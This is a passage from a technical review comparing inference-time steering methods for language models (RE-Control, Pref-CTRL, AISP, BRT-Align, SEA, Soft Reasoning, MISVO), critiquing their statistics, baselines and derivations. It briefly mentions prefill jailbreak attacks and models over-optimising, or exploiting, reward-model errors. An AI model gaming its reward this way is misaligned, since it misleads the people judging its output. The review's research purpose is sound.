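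The second term, the regulariser, is the squared difference between V for the model's own finished response and V for the preferred answer:

(V(generated) − V(preferred))²

Ashrafi and colleagues added the regulariser to prevent over-optimisation. It probably also sets the scale of the values. The margin loss depends only on a difference between values, so alone it would let V rise without limit for preferred answers. The regulariser ties those values to the value of the generated response, which the original RE-Control loss ties to an actual reward. But it also pulls the two values together when the human answer is much better than the model's.

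The team tested both methods on 1,000 prompts from each dataset with Vicuna 7B and Hermes 3 8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. Three language models judged the responses against the human-preferred answers: Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model and GPT-5.1. UltraRM provided the rewards.

| Model and dataset | Method | Win rate: Llama / DeepSeek / GPT-5.1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
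| Vicuna, SHP | RE-Control | 66.8% / 66.7% / 53.5% | −2.65 |
| | Pref-CTRL | 73.5% / 70.0% / 53.7% | −2.45 |
| Hermes, SHP | RE-Control | 79.8% / 74.8% / 60.9% | −2.30 |
| | Pref-CTRL | 80.4% / 76.4% / 61.4% | −2.17 |
| Vicuna, HH-RLHF | RE-Control | 81.9% / 85.4% / 73.3% | −5.41 |
| | Pref-CTRL | 82.9% / 85.6% / 74.6% | −5.29 |
| Hermes, HH-RLHF | RE-Control | 85.5% / 84.0% / 73.1% | −4.32 |
| | Pref-CTRL | 85.7% / 84.3% / 73.6% | −4.27 |

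Pref-CTRL came out ahead in all 12 comparisons, but most of the gains are tiny. The largest, 6.7 and 3.3 points, are for Vicuna on SHP with the Llama and DeepSeek judges. GPT-5.1 saw almost no difference between the same two sets of responses. The other ten gains average about 0.6 points. (DPO, which changes the weights, beat Pref-CTRL in ten of the 12 comparisons.)

With GPT-5.1 as the judge, Pref-CTRL leads by 53.7% to 53.5%, and the paper marks this difference as statistically significant at the 5% level. On 1,000 prompts, the lead is a net difference of two prompts, which cannot be significant in a paired test. Even if the methods had differed on only two prompts and Pref-CTRL had won both, chance would produce that result a quarter of the time.

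The two new terms seem to work well only together. With the margin loss alone, Vicuna's reward on HH-RLHF rose slightly, but its win rate with the DeepSeek judge fell from 85.4% to 82.5%. This pattern is consistent with over-optimisation, which Ashrafi and colleagues suggest as the explanation. With the regulariser alone, Vicuna's reward on SHP was lower than RE-Control's.

The paper also compares Pref-CTRL with best-of-N, using Hermes on HH-RLHF. Pref-CTRL's win rate was 85.7% against 85.3% for best-of-N with Llama as the judge, 84.3% against 78.9% with DeepSeek, and 73.6% against 72.1% with GPT-5.1. Pref-CTRL had a clear lead only with DeepSeek. The paper doesn't state N, so best-of-N could have used four samples or a hundred. CAST, which adds a steering vector only when the prompt meets a condition, beat Pref-CTRL with two of the three judges.

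In the transfer tests, the value functions steered responses to prompts from datasets they hadn't been trained on. With Llama as the judge, Pref-CTRL raised the win rate on PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers 19 categories of harm, from 81% to 83% after training on SHP and from 78% to 80% after training on HH-RLHF. On Nectar, a collection of ranked responses from many models, the win rate rose from 30.7% to 32.3%. With DeepSeek as the judge, it rose by two points in all three tests. Each gain is only about one standard error if there were 1,000 prompts and the two sets of judgements were independent. The gains in all six comparisons are together more persuasive than any one of them, although the comparisons share prompts and responses, so they aren't independent.

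### How these methods differ from AISP

| | RE-Control and Pref-CTRL | AISP |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hidden states and rewards from responses to the training prompts; Pref-CTRL also uses preference pairs | None, apart from ten prompts for tuning |
| Gradients | 30 to 200 steps through the value network for each token | None |
| Complete responses per prompt | 1 | 1,024 |
| Feedback | A predicted reward at each token | The reward model's score at the end of each response |

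RE-Control fits each control input to the text the model has written, so it avoids AISP's problem of averaging vectors that acted on different sentences. However, its feedback is only a prediction from the learned value function, while AISP's comes directly from the reward model. AISP, in turn, gets only one score for all the control inputs in a response.

Kanai and colleagues present AISP's lack of training as an advantage. It does help a developer who changes reward models often or has few prompts, but AISP no longer saves computation over many prompts. RE-Control's training data for SHP requires 349,000 responses, and AISP generates that many after about 341 prompts. AISP then continues to generate 1,024 responses for each new prompt, while RE-Control generates one.

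### Conflicting scores for RE-Control

In the main comparison by Kanai and colleagues, RE-Control scored below ordinary best-of-1,024 in all 12 settings. Its UltraRM score with Vicuna on SHP was −5.67, whereas Ashrafi and colleagues reported −2.65 for RE-Control with the same language model, dataset and reward model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a three-point difference means that annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response about 95% of the time. AISP scored −1.46, so its lead over RE-Control is 4.21 points by the first figure and 1.19 by the second.

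| | Kong and colleagues | Kanai and colleagues | Ashrafi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM score, Vicuna on SHP | −5.38 | −5.67 | −2.65 |
| UltraRM score, Vicuna on HH-RLHF | Used another reward model | −4.43 | −5.41 |
| Maximum response length | 128 tokens | 128 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Gradient steps on SHP | 50 of size 1 | Defaults from Kong and colleagues' code | 100 of size 1 |
| Value network for SHP | 2 layers | 3 layers | 3 layers |
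| Learning rate of the value network | 0.0001 | Tuned, from 0.00001 to 10 | 0.00001 |

Response length, the most obvious explanation, can account for both differences only if it has opposite effects on the two datasets. A limit of 128 tokens cuts many answers off in mid-sentence, and a reward model may well score an unfinished answer lower. But on HH-RLHF, the longer responses score about one point less.

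Prompt formatting is another possibility. In Kong and colleagues' test, adding one sentence to the prompt raised Vicuna's reward on SHP by 0.85, nearly three times the effect of RE-Control. Kanai and colleagues also found that the public RE-Control code omitted a preprocessing step for HH-RLHF, which includes removing the dataset's own response, and they added the step. Ashrafi and colleagues reproduced RE-Control from the official code and don't mention this correction.

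Ashrafi and colleagues also used twice as many gradient steps on SHP as Kong and colleagues. Kanai and colleagues tuned the value network's learning rate but kept the default steering settings. Their RE-Control score of −5.67 is almost identical to the −5.68 that Kong and colleagues reported for Vicuna without steering, so RE-Control may have had little effect in their test. With Llama 3 on SHP, Kanai and colleagues reported −9.28 for RE-Control, far below the −4.64 that Kong and colleagues reported for the unsteered model. This large gap suggests that the prompts, model version or steering settings differed in an important way.

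Neither Kanai and colleagues' main table nor Ashrafi and colleagues' includes the unsteered model's score. The published figures are compatible with unsteered Vicuna scoring about −2.7 in the Pref-CTRL set-up, in which case RE-Control adds nothing there, or −5, in which case RE-Control is much better than the AISP paper suggests.

A fair test would run every method on the same prompts, with the same template, maximum length and reward model, and would include the unsteered model. Each method should get the same amount of tuning, and the final judge should be a model or person not used in the search. The value network should also be trained several times from different random starting points, since results can vary between runs.

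The test should also give the methods equal compute. RE-Control had one attempt at each prompt, while AISP had 1,024. Because RE-Control samples its tokens, it could generate many steered responses, and the reward model could pick the best. At the speeds Kong and colleagues measured, about 630 steered responses take as long as 1,024 unsteered ones. The test should compare the methods at several compute budgets, count gradient steps and reward-model calls, and spread the compute used to train the value network over the number of prompts it will serve. It should also report latency, since AISP's rounds are sequential.

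### How errors in the value function mislead steering

As discussed in the first section, small errors in a value function can add up over a long response. In Rohatgi and colleagues' example, a model picks A, B or C with equal probability at each step, and a response is acceptable only if it contains no C. A perfect value function would produce A and B equally often. Suppose the learned one is 10% too high whenever the latest token is A. Sampling in proportion to these values gives A a probability of 0.524 instead of 0.5, a difference that is hardly noticeable at any one step.

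After 100 tokens, the total variation distance between the response distribution and the correct one is about 0.19, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. After 1,000 tokens it is about 0.55. The errors accumulate because they are all in the same direction and because each choice becomes part of the prefix for the next.

A correct value function can also fail to steer the model if it is one token late. In a second example from the same paper, tokens are 0 or 1 and the reward is the share of 1s. The value function rates the text only up to the previous token, so it gives both candidates for the next token the same value. The output is therefore exactly that of the unguided model, and the probability of a 1 stays at 0.5 instead of the ideal 0.73.

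These examples concern sampling, but RE-Control, which uses gradient ascent, is open to the same problems. It may be more vulnerable to errors in V, because gradient ascent moves toward points where V is high, including those where V is high by mistake.

Another weakness of RE-Control is that its network learns which pre-logits tend to occur in high-scoring responses, not which changes to a pre-logit will raise the score. If answers about cooking usually score higher than answers about law, V will be higher for pre-logits typical of cooking text, and the gradient for a legal question will point partly towards cooking. The control input changes only the choice of the next token, and the training data doesn't show how such a change affects the reward.

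Two papers presented at ICML examined whether a model's internal signals can predict its behaviour or only describe the text so far. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, tested three methods for identifying a harmful action before the model takes it, and reported negative results across three families of models. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* found that features that detect a behaviour in existing text poorly predict what the model will do later, but probes trained on future behaviour predicted the most likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. RE-Control's value function is also trained on a future outcome, the reward at the end.

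Training with the Bellman equation may also limit how much errors build up. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't grow with output length if the value function is consistent, meaning it is the exact value function for some other reward. The Bellman loss pushes the network towards this condition, although a small network that takes only the pre-logit as input will not meet it exactly.

Their remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which moves at random through the tree of unfinished responses, sometimes adding a token and sometimes removing one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the value function. If the values drop after a bad token, VGB can go back and replace it. They prove that this prevents errors from growing with the length of the response for a broad class of value functions. RE-Control never removes a token, so an early mistake stays in the prefix.

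### BRT-Align, which intervenes only when a response looks unsafe

RE-Control changes the pre-logit at every token, even when the response is already good. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses a value function to decide whether to intervene. Its method, BRT-Align, comes from reachability analysis, which engineers use to find the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a vehicle or aircraft will collide or otherwise fail.

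For text, the failure is offensive language. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets gives the text so far a probability c of being offensive, and the safety margin is

ℓ = 0.5 − c

In BRT-Align, the value V of a hidden state is the lowest margin that the response will reach from that point on without intervention, whereas RE-Control predicts the average final reward. If the margins are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the value at the start is −0.1, even though the final margin is positive. Karnik and Bansal also trained a simpler version that predicts only the final margin.

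At each token, BRT-Align follows this rule:

- If V is above a threshold, between 0 and 0.3 depending on the model, do nothing.
- Otherwise, draw random vectors no longer than a radius R, and add the one that gives the highest V.

BRT-Align searches with random perturbations, as AISP does, but its value network scores each one without requiring a completed response. BRT-Align also acts on the model's 20th layer instead of the pre-logit.

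When used to detect offensive responses from Llama 2 7B, the worst-moment version flagged 98.5% of them and wrongly flagged 25% of inoffensive ones. About 14% of the model's responses to BeaverTails, one of the three test datasets, were offensive. If the error rates are the same on that dataset, about six in ten warnings are false. RE-Control's value function, retrained on the same safety margin, flagged almost nothing. The comparison used a fixed threshold of zero, and a higher one might have suited RE-Control's value function better because it predicts the average.

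The next table compares the steering results of the two methods. The middle columns show averages over five training runs, using only prompts to which the unsteered model responded offensively. The last column covers all prompts in a single run.

| Model | Made inoffensive by RE-Control | Made inoffensive by BRT-Align | Inoffensive on all prompts: unsteered / RE-Control / BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
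| Qwen2 1.5B | 33.4% | 84.8% | 92.0% / 93.2% / 96.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.4% | 73.1% | 90.1% / 93.7% / 95.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 69.4% | 92.5% / 94.3% / 96.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 16.9% | 54.0% | 96.1% / 96.4% / 97.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 40.4% | 67.4% | 98.1% / 98.0% / 98.3% |

BRT-Align corrected far more of the offensive responses and was several times faster, since it avoids gradient steps. Over all prompts, the improvement was only 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points because most responses were already inoffensive. For gpt-oss, correcting 67% of the offensive responses should have raised the overall share of inoffensive responses to about 99.4%, but it reached only 98.3%. Some interventions may have made inoffensive responses offensive, although the two figures come from different sets of runs. RE-Control's results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 26 percentage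 points for three of the five models.

The same classifier defined the safety margin and scored the results, so BRT-Align could succeed by producing text that the classifier misclassifies as inoffensive. Some of the steered text makes little sense, such as a question Llama 2 generated about how readers would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". On the offensive prompts, BRT-Align's coherence was lower than RE-Control's for every model. With Ministral, it was 0.42, compared with 0.56 for RE-Control.

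Karnik and Bansal say that BRT-Align perturbs the hidden state minimally, but the radius they chose for Qwen2 was 100, and the longest hidden state they measured in that model had a length of 80. Although the method limits when it intervenes, a single intervention can therefore be larger than the state it changes.

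## SEA and Soft Reasoning, which search other continuous spaces

SEA and Soft Reasoning, like AISP, search a continuous space afresh for each prompt, without the value function that RE-Control, Pref-CTRL and BRT-Align need trained in advance. SEA revises the logits of a whole response by following the gradient of the reward model. Soft Reasoning perturbs a single vector at the start of the answer.

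### SEA's energy and update

SEA stands for Simple Energy Adaptation. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, start from the reward-tilted distribution and rewrite it with an energy, a quantity that is low for probable responses:

E(x, y) = −log p(y | x) − r(x, y)/λ

The tilted distribution q⋆ is proportional to exp(−E). In the three-token example from the first section, with λ = 1 and a reward of 1.5 for B, token A has an energy of 0.41 and B has −0.09, so B is more likely under q⋆. The normalising constant is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the gradient and SEA doesn't need to estimate it.

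The update is a form of Langevin sampling, which combines gradient steps with random noise:

y ← y − s ∇E(x, y) + noise

Here s is the step size. (The paper defines E with the opposite sign but still subtracts its gradient, which would lower the reward. This is presumably a sign error, since the rewards rise.) Without noise, y would settle at the nearest low point of E. With small steps and Gaussian noise of variance 2s, y keeps moving and, over a long run, visits each region in proportion to exp(−E).

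SEA doesn't meet these conditions. The published algorithm adds noise of variance 1 whatever the step size, and the code uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that they usually stop before the process converges. SEA is therefore better described as a noisy search for a low-energy response than as sampling from q⋆. The noise isn't essential either, since removing it in one test raised the share of harmful responses only from 5.6% to 6.7%.

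### From logits to text

In SEA, y is a table of logits with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the table for a 128-token response has about 16 million numbers. A mask narrows the search to the base model's most likely tokens, 10 per position for safety and truthfulness tasks and 1,000 for mathematics.

The reward model takes tokens as input, but choosing the token with the highest logit has no useful gradient. SEA works around this with the straight-through estimator. The reward model scores the text made of the top tokens, but SEA computes the gradient as if each position held a blend of tokens weighted by their softmax probabilities.

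Suppose the logits for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model's gradient indicates that each unit of weight shifted to B would raise the reward by 1. If we ignore noise and the base model's term, a step of size 1 changes the logits to 1.84, 1.18 and −0.02. A still has the highest logit, so it stays in the text. After three steps, B has the highest logit and replaces A. The gradient estimated B's effect from a text that contained A, so the real change in reward may differ from the estimate.

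The full procedure has four steps:

1. Generate an ordinary response and keep its logits.
2. Update every position together, usually in four parallel runs from different starting responses.
3. Turn the final logits into text, using the base model's likely tokens to keep it fluent.
4. Ask the model to rewrite the text, completing unfinished sentences and removing repetition.

The rewrite is necessary because the number of positions stays fixed during the search, so the text may stop too early or run on.

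AISP needs only a score from the reward model, while SEA needs the reward model's weights, enough memory to compute gradients through it, and a way to feed it blends of tokens. Feeding in blends is simplest if the reward model and the language model share a vocabulary, as the Llama 3 models in the main experiments do.

### SEA's results

Yuan and colleagues steered four Llama models with GRM, a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They tested truthfulness on 100 questions from TruthfulQA and safety on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, using a separate classifier to identify harmful responses. The baselines were best-of-N with up to 64 samples, rejection sampling, ARGS and a beam search over chunks of text.

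| Language model | Harmful responses: unsteered / best-of-64 / SEA | Truthful answers: unsteered / best-of-64 / SEA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.0% / 43.8% / 5.6% | 59% / 78% / 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% / 28.3% / 6.9% | 64% / 74% / 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.4% / 8.8% / 3.8% | 62% / 72% / 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.8% / 0.8% / 0.2% | 72% / 77% / 89% |

SEA's safety gains on the two smaller base models are large. Beam search, the best baseline for the 1B model, left 24.8% of responses harmful. In a separate test with the 8B model, RE-Control left 7.7% harmful, twice SEA's rate.

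But the reward model may not account for most of the improvement. When Yuan and colleagues removed it from the search, the 1B model's harmful responses still fell from 66.0% to 19.6%, about three quarters of the full reduction. They attribute this to the random movement, which explores more responses. The rewriting step is another possible cause, since a model asked to rewrite a harmful answer may tone it down. Yuan and colleagues report no ablation without this step, and they don't mention rewriting the baselines' responses.

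The main mathematics tests used the 1B Instruct model on 200 problems from each of two datasets. SEA solved 58.0% of the GSM8K problems and best-of-64 solved 57.0%, a difference of two problems. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, SEA solved 32.0%, the unsteered model 27.5% and best-of-64 16.0%. The best-of-N baseline looks faulty here. Best-of-8 had an average reward of 4.84, below the unsteered model's 6.19, which shouldn't happen if both draw from the same distribution. The extra samples probably came from a more random decoder. In a further GSM8K test with the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, SEA solved 55%, best-of-64 46% and the unsteered model 32%.

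SEA did well against attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer, which best-of-N handles badly. In a test with 50 requests, no such attack succeeded against the 1B Instruct model with SEA, regardless of how many opening words it supplied. Yuan and colleagues credit SEA's simultaneous updates, which can raise the probability of words such as "However" and "illegal" throughout the response, while ordinary generation has to continue from the bad opening.

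To check for over-optimisation, three other language models judged the responses. SEA's win rate was 90% to 93%, compared with 71% to 76% for best-of-256, which is good evidence that SEA did more than exploit GRM's errors. The paper also reports a KL divergence of 3.91 nats for SEA, close to the 3.86 for best-of-128, but that comparison is doubtful. Another plot in the paper shows divergences of about 5 to 8 nats at each position of one response, which would add up to hundreds of nats over the response. The 3.91 may be an average per token, while the best-of-N figure covers a whole response.

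SEA is fairly fast. With the 8B model on two A100 processors, four runs of 50 steps took 9.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.3 seconds for best-of-64 and 11.3 seconds for best-of-128. Ten steps took 5.8 seconds and worked almost as well, leaving 4.0% of responses harmful. The gradients raise memory use to 48 GB per processor, compared with 28 GB for best-of-64.

### Soft Reasoning

*Soft Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses reasoning problems rather than human preferences. The method changes the embedding of the answer's first token, the vector that represents the token when the model reads it. The model generates all later tokens by greedy decoding, so this vector determines the whole answer.

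Trying a vector means generating an answer, which is slow. Zhu and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, a standard way to maximise a function that is expensive to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next trial:

1. Find the most likely first token and take its embedding z.
2. Make five versions, xᵢ = z + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is Gaussian noise, and generate an answer from each.
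3. Show all five answers to the same language model and ask it for a new solution. An answer that agrees with this solution scores 1 and any other scores 0. Add the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, as a measure of coherence.
4. Fit a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of any untried vector and how uncertain that prediction is.
5. Choose new vectors by expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best score so far, counting a worse result as zero.
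6. Repeat until the score changes by less than 0.01, for at most four rounds.

For a prediction with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a best score so far of f⋆, the expected improvement is

(μ − f⋆) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (μ − f⋆)/s

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal, and z here is just a number. Suppose there has been one trial, and the Gaussian process starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere. If the trial scored 1, a nearby vector with a correlation of 0.9 has an expected improvement of 0.13, and a distant one has 0.08, so the search stays close. If the trial scored −1, the values are 0.23 and 1.08, and the search moves away.

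Bayesian optimisation works poorly beyond 20 or 30 dimensions, and an embedding in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096. Soft Reasoning searches a 50-dimensional space instead and uses a random matrix to map each point to a full embedding. This loses nothing if the score depends on at most 50 directions, which is an assumption. In practice, accuracy on GSM8K varied little across 50 random matrices.

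They tested the method on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. GSM-Hard has the problems of GSM8K with larger numbers, SVAMP has simpler arithmetic problems, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts. These are the accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the strongest baseline in each case:

| Benchmark | No examples in the prompt: greedy / best baseline / Soft Reasoning | Eight examples: greedy / best baseline / Soft Reasoning |
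|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.0% / 73.9% / 79.4% | 77.4% / 81.1% / 84.3% |
| GSM-Hard | 14.0% / 25.7% / 28.2% | 28.0% / 32.7% / 35.7% |
| SVAMP | 61.0% / 83.2% / 88.2% | 83.0% / 88.2% / 90.2% |
| StrategyQA | 58.5% / 64.7% / 67.2% | 68.5% / 73.4% / 75.6% |

The baselines for Soft Reasoning include majority voting over five sampled answers and RAP, a tree search over reasoning steps. Soft Reasoning took 23 minutes on GSM8K, compared with about 27 for voting and 185 for RAP. Its accuracy advantage shrank on a stronger model, the 70-billion-parameter Qwen2. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 94.3% on GSM8K and voting scored 94.0%.

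It is unclear how much of the gain comes from Bayesian optimisation. Without examples in the prompt, 65% of the GSM8K searches stopped after the first round and 95% after the second. Random points in 50 dimensions also tend to be about equally far apart, so the Gaussian process can infer little from a few trials. The paper compares several rules for choosing the next vector but doesn't compare them with the same number of random draws.

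The scoring rule is also questionable. Zhu and colleagues intend coherence only to break ties, but two 100-token answers with average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3 per token differ by 10 in total log-probability, which outweighs the verifier's single point. Removing the verifier's score lowered accuracy on GSM8K by only 2.6 percentage points. Better selection could help a great deal, because at least one generated answer was correct for 91.8% of the questions, whereas the final accuracy was 79.4%.

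Perturbing more tokens made Soft Reasoning worse. On GSM8K without examples, accuracy fell from 79.4% with one token to 69.7% with five and 52.2% with 20, slightly below greedy decoding. AISP perturbs every position and still improves on best-of-N. One likely reason is that AISP has up to 1,024 trials, while Soft Reasoning has only a handful. Another is that AISP's noise only affects which token comes next, so the model's input is always real tokens. In Soft Reasoning, the noisy embeddings are part of the input and stay in the context for the rest of the answer.

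### How the three searches differ

| | AISP | SEA | Soft Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | A vector added to the pre-logit at each position | The logits at each position | The first token's embedding |
| Numbers searched, for a 128-token response from an 8B Llama model | 524,288 | About 16 million before masking | 50, mapped to 4,096 |
| Gradients | None | Through the language model and the reward model | None |
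| Search effort per prompt | 1,024 responses | Usually four runs of 10 to 50 or more steps | Five answers per round, for up to four rounds |
| Can unit tests guide the search? | Yes | No | Yes |

Unit tests, such as those in HumanEval, provide a score but no gradient. AISP could use the share of tests passed as its reward, and Soft Reasoning could use it in place of the verifier. SEA could use tests to choose among its finished responses, but not to guide its updates, which require a gradient. Searching is hard for both gradient-free methods if every program fails every test, because equal scores don't indicate which way to move. Kanai and colleagues didn't try guiding AISP with HumanEval's tests.

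None of the three papers tests its method against either of the others, though Kanai and colleagues suggest that Soft Reasoning perturbs only one token because Bayesian optimisation is difficult in larger spaces. On GSM8K, AISP scored 67.5%, SEA scored 58.0% with a 1B-parameter model, and Soft Reasoning scored up to 84.3% with an instruction-tuned 8B Llama model. We can't rank the methods by these scores because the models, prompts and scoring signals differed.

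## MISVO, which replaces weighted averaging with a policy gradient

MISVO (Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization) adds a vector to the pre-logit at every position, as AISP does, and optimizes the vectors from scratch for each prompt. It updates them with a policy gradient instead of a weighted average, and penalizes them by how much they change the model's token probabilities instead of by their length. Entesari and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published the method in September 2026 and compared it directly with AISP.

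### Learning from sampled tokens

AISP gets its variety from noise in the pre-logits and then always picks the top token. MISVO adds no noise. It samples each token from the steered probabilities, softmax(W(z + u) + b), and learns which tokens came up in the better responses:

1. Set the vector uₜ to zero at every position t.
2. Sample K responses from the steered model and score each one.
3. Subtract from each score the average score of the other K − 1 responses. The result is the response's advantage.
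4. At each position, compute gₜ, the average over the K responses of advantage × Wᵀ(e − p).
5. Replace uₜ with uₜ + η(gₜ − λF̄ₜuₜ), where η is the step size and the second term comes from the penalty.
6. Return to step 2. After the last round, output the best response from any round.

In step 4, p holds the probabilities used to sample the token, and e has a 1 for the sampled token and a 0 for every other. The difference e − p is the logit change that raises the log-probability of that token fastest, and Wᵀ turns it into a direction for the pre-logit. This estimator, called REINFORCE, needs no gradient from the reward model and no backward pass through the language model's layers, so unit tests can serve as the reward.

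In the three-token example, suppose four one-token responses are A, A, B and C, with a reward of 1.5 for B and zero for the others. B's advantage is 1.5. Each of the others has an advantage of −0.5, because the rewards of the remaining three responses average 0.5. The estimated gradient is (−0.25, 0.375), which lowers A's logit and raises B's. The exact gradient of the expected reward is (−0.24, 0.28), so the estimate points in roughly the right direction. Subtracting the other responses' average reward from each response's reward makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't bias the estimate, because that average doesn't depend on the response's own tokens.

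Before MISVO, *Seek in the Dark* (2025) ran a policy gradient separately for each prompt to solve reasoning problems, applying it to the hidden states that feed the output layer.

### Credit for noise and credit for tokens

MPPI's weighted average and the policy gradient are closely related. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* builds the MPPI update from the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the controller's random samples. *Unifying Model Predictive Path Integral Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a policy gradient becomes MPPI's update if its objective is the expected value of exp(reward) instead of the expected reward.

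The more important difference is that AISP draws noise vectors, so its score is (v − u)/σ², while MISVO draws tokens, so its score is Wᵀ(e − p). Suppose the pre-logit has 2,048 entries and the model is 99% sure of the next token. AISP's noise, with a variance of 0.5 per entry, has a typical length of 32 at that position. This noise may well leave the token unchanged, but the whole vector still enters the average with the rollout's weight. If MISVO draws the likely token, e − p has a length of at most 0.014, so the position contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

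The methods also differ when every response in a round gets the same score and the scores therefore contain no information. MISVO's advantages are then all zero, so the reward doesn't move the vectors, but AISP's mean still drifts at random.

MISVO shares two of AISP's weaknesses. It uses a single score for every token in a response, and it applies each uₜ at a fixed position, whatever text comes before it.

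### The Fisher penalty

MISVO's penalty is an approximation to the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered token probabilities.

To derive it, write δ = Wu for the change in the logits, and imagine turning the steering up gradually, from sδ with s = 0 to sδ with s = 1. If pₛ is the distribution at strength s, then

KL(pₛ ‖ p₀) = s Eₛ[δ] − log E₀[exp(sδ)]

where Eₛ is the average over tokens drawn from pₛ. The derivative of Eₛ[δ] with respect to s is Varₛ(δ), the variance of the logit change under pₛ. The derivative of the logarithm is Eₛ[δ], which cancels. The divergence therefore grows at the rate s Varₛ(δ), and at full strength

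KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) = ∫₀¹ s Varₛ(δ) ds

This is exact. If u is small, the variance hardly changes along the way, so we can use its value at s = 0 and take it out of the integral. The integral of s is ½, which gives

KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) ≈ ½ Var₀(Wu) = ½ uᵀFu, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

F is the Fisher information matrix, and p is the unsteered distribution p₀. Adding 5 to every logit gives a variance of zero and therefore no penalty, which is right because it changes no probability. Raising the logits of some likely tokens relative to others gives a large penalty.

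These three vectors from the three-token example all have the same length, 1.5, so a penalty on length, like AISP's, can't tell them apart:

| u | Effect on the logits | Fisher penalty | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.06, 1.06) | Raises A and B equally | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| (0, 1.5) | Raises B | 0.208 | 0.272 |
| (1.06, −1.06) | Raises A, lowers B | 0.412 | 0.189 |

The penalty correctly ranks the first vector as the mildest but reverses the other two. When the vectors are a tenth as long, the penalty is within 10% of the exact value for all three.

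The approximation is worst when strong steering promotes a token that the model would almost never choose. If a token has a probability of 0.001 and steering raises its logit by 10, its probability becomes 0.957. The exact divergence is 6.4 nats, but the Fisher penalty is only 0.05 because it uses the token's variance before steering, which is close to zero. This is a serious underestimate for a method meant to keep a model close to its normal behaviour.

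F depends on p and therefore on the text so far. MISVO averages F over the first round's responses and keeps that average, F̄, for the remaining rounds. The first round's responses come from the unsteered model because every u is still zero. In a model with 2,048-entry pre-logits, the full matrix for one position would have 4.2 million entries. The software never builds this matrix and instead computes the product Fu directly, with one multiplication by W and one by Wᵀ.

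Other steering work also measures distance by KL divergence. *FishBack* (2026) uses the same quadratic approximation for vectors added at a model's intermediate layers. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) argues for judging steering by the change in output probabilities rather than by Euclidean distance.

### From one token to a whole response

The divergences are summed over a whole response written by the steered model, so changing uₜ affects the total in two ways. It changes the probabilities at position t and the text that later vectors act on. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient splits exactly into one term for each effect. MISVO ignores the effect on later text because estimating it from samples would be very noisy.

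They also prove that the combined error from ignoring later text and keeping F̄ fixed is at most a constant times the squared size of the steering. Halving all the vectors roughly halves the true gradient but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter. For a response of fixed length, F̄u therefore matches the full gradient more closely as the steering shrinks. The effect on later text is small when the steering is small because each later token's divergence is roughly quadratic in the steering at that token.

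The theorem provides little information about large vectors. One of its constants includes the square root of the vocabulary size, which is 256 for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. That constant multiplies the summed lengths of all the earlier vectors. Entesari and colleagues state that the result doesn't guarantee accuracy for large interventions or limit how errors build up over many updates.

### Rewards with equal numbers of samples

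The experiments used four instruction-tuned models: LFM2.5 1.2B from Liquid AI, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-4 (14B). For each prompt, every method generated 256 responses with the two smaller models, in 16 rounds of 16, and 1,024 with the two larger ones, in 32 rounds of 32. Each response could be up to 512 tokens long. Best-of-N used top-p sampling.

On SHP, a small Skywork reward model with 0.6 billion parameters scored responses to 500 prompts. These are the average rewards of the best responses over three runs:

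| Model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |

Both steering methods beat best-of-N on every model, which supports the earlier finding that AISP's search helps on SHP. MISVO scored 0.20 to 0.29 higher than AISP on three models. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response about 56% of the time. AISP scored 0.27 higher on Llama, but MISVO's standard deviation between runs was 0.35, so it's unclear which is better on that model.

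The same Skywork model guided the search and graded the results, as UltraRM did in half of the AISP experiments, but the MISVO experiments had no second judge. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the rewards show about real preference. MISVO's diversity and coherence were close to those of best-of-N, and AISP had the highest diversity on all four models.

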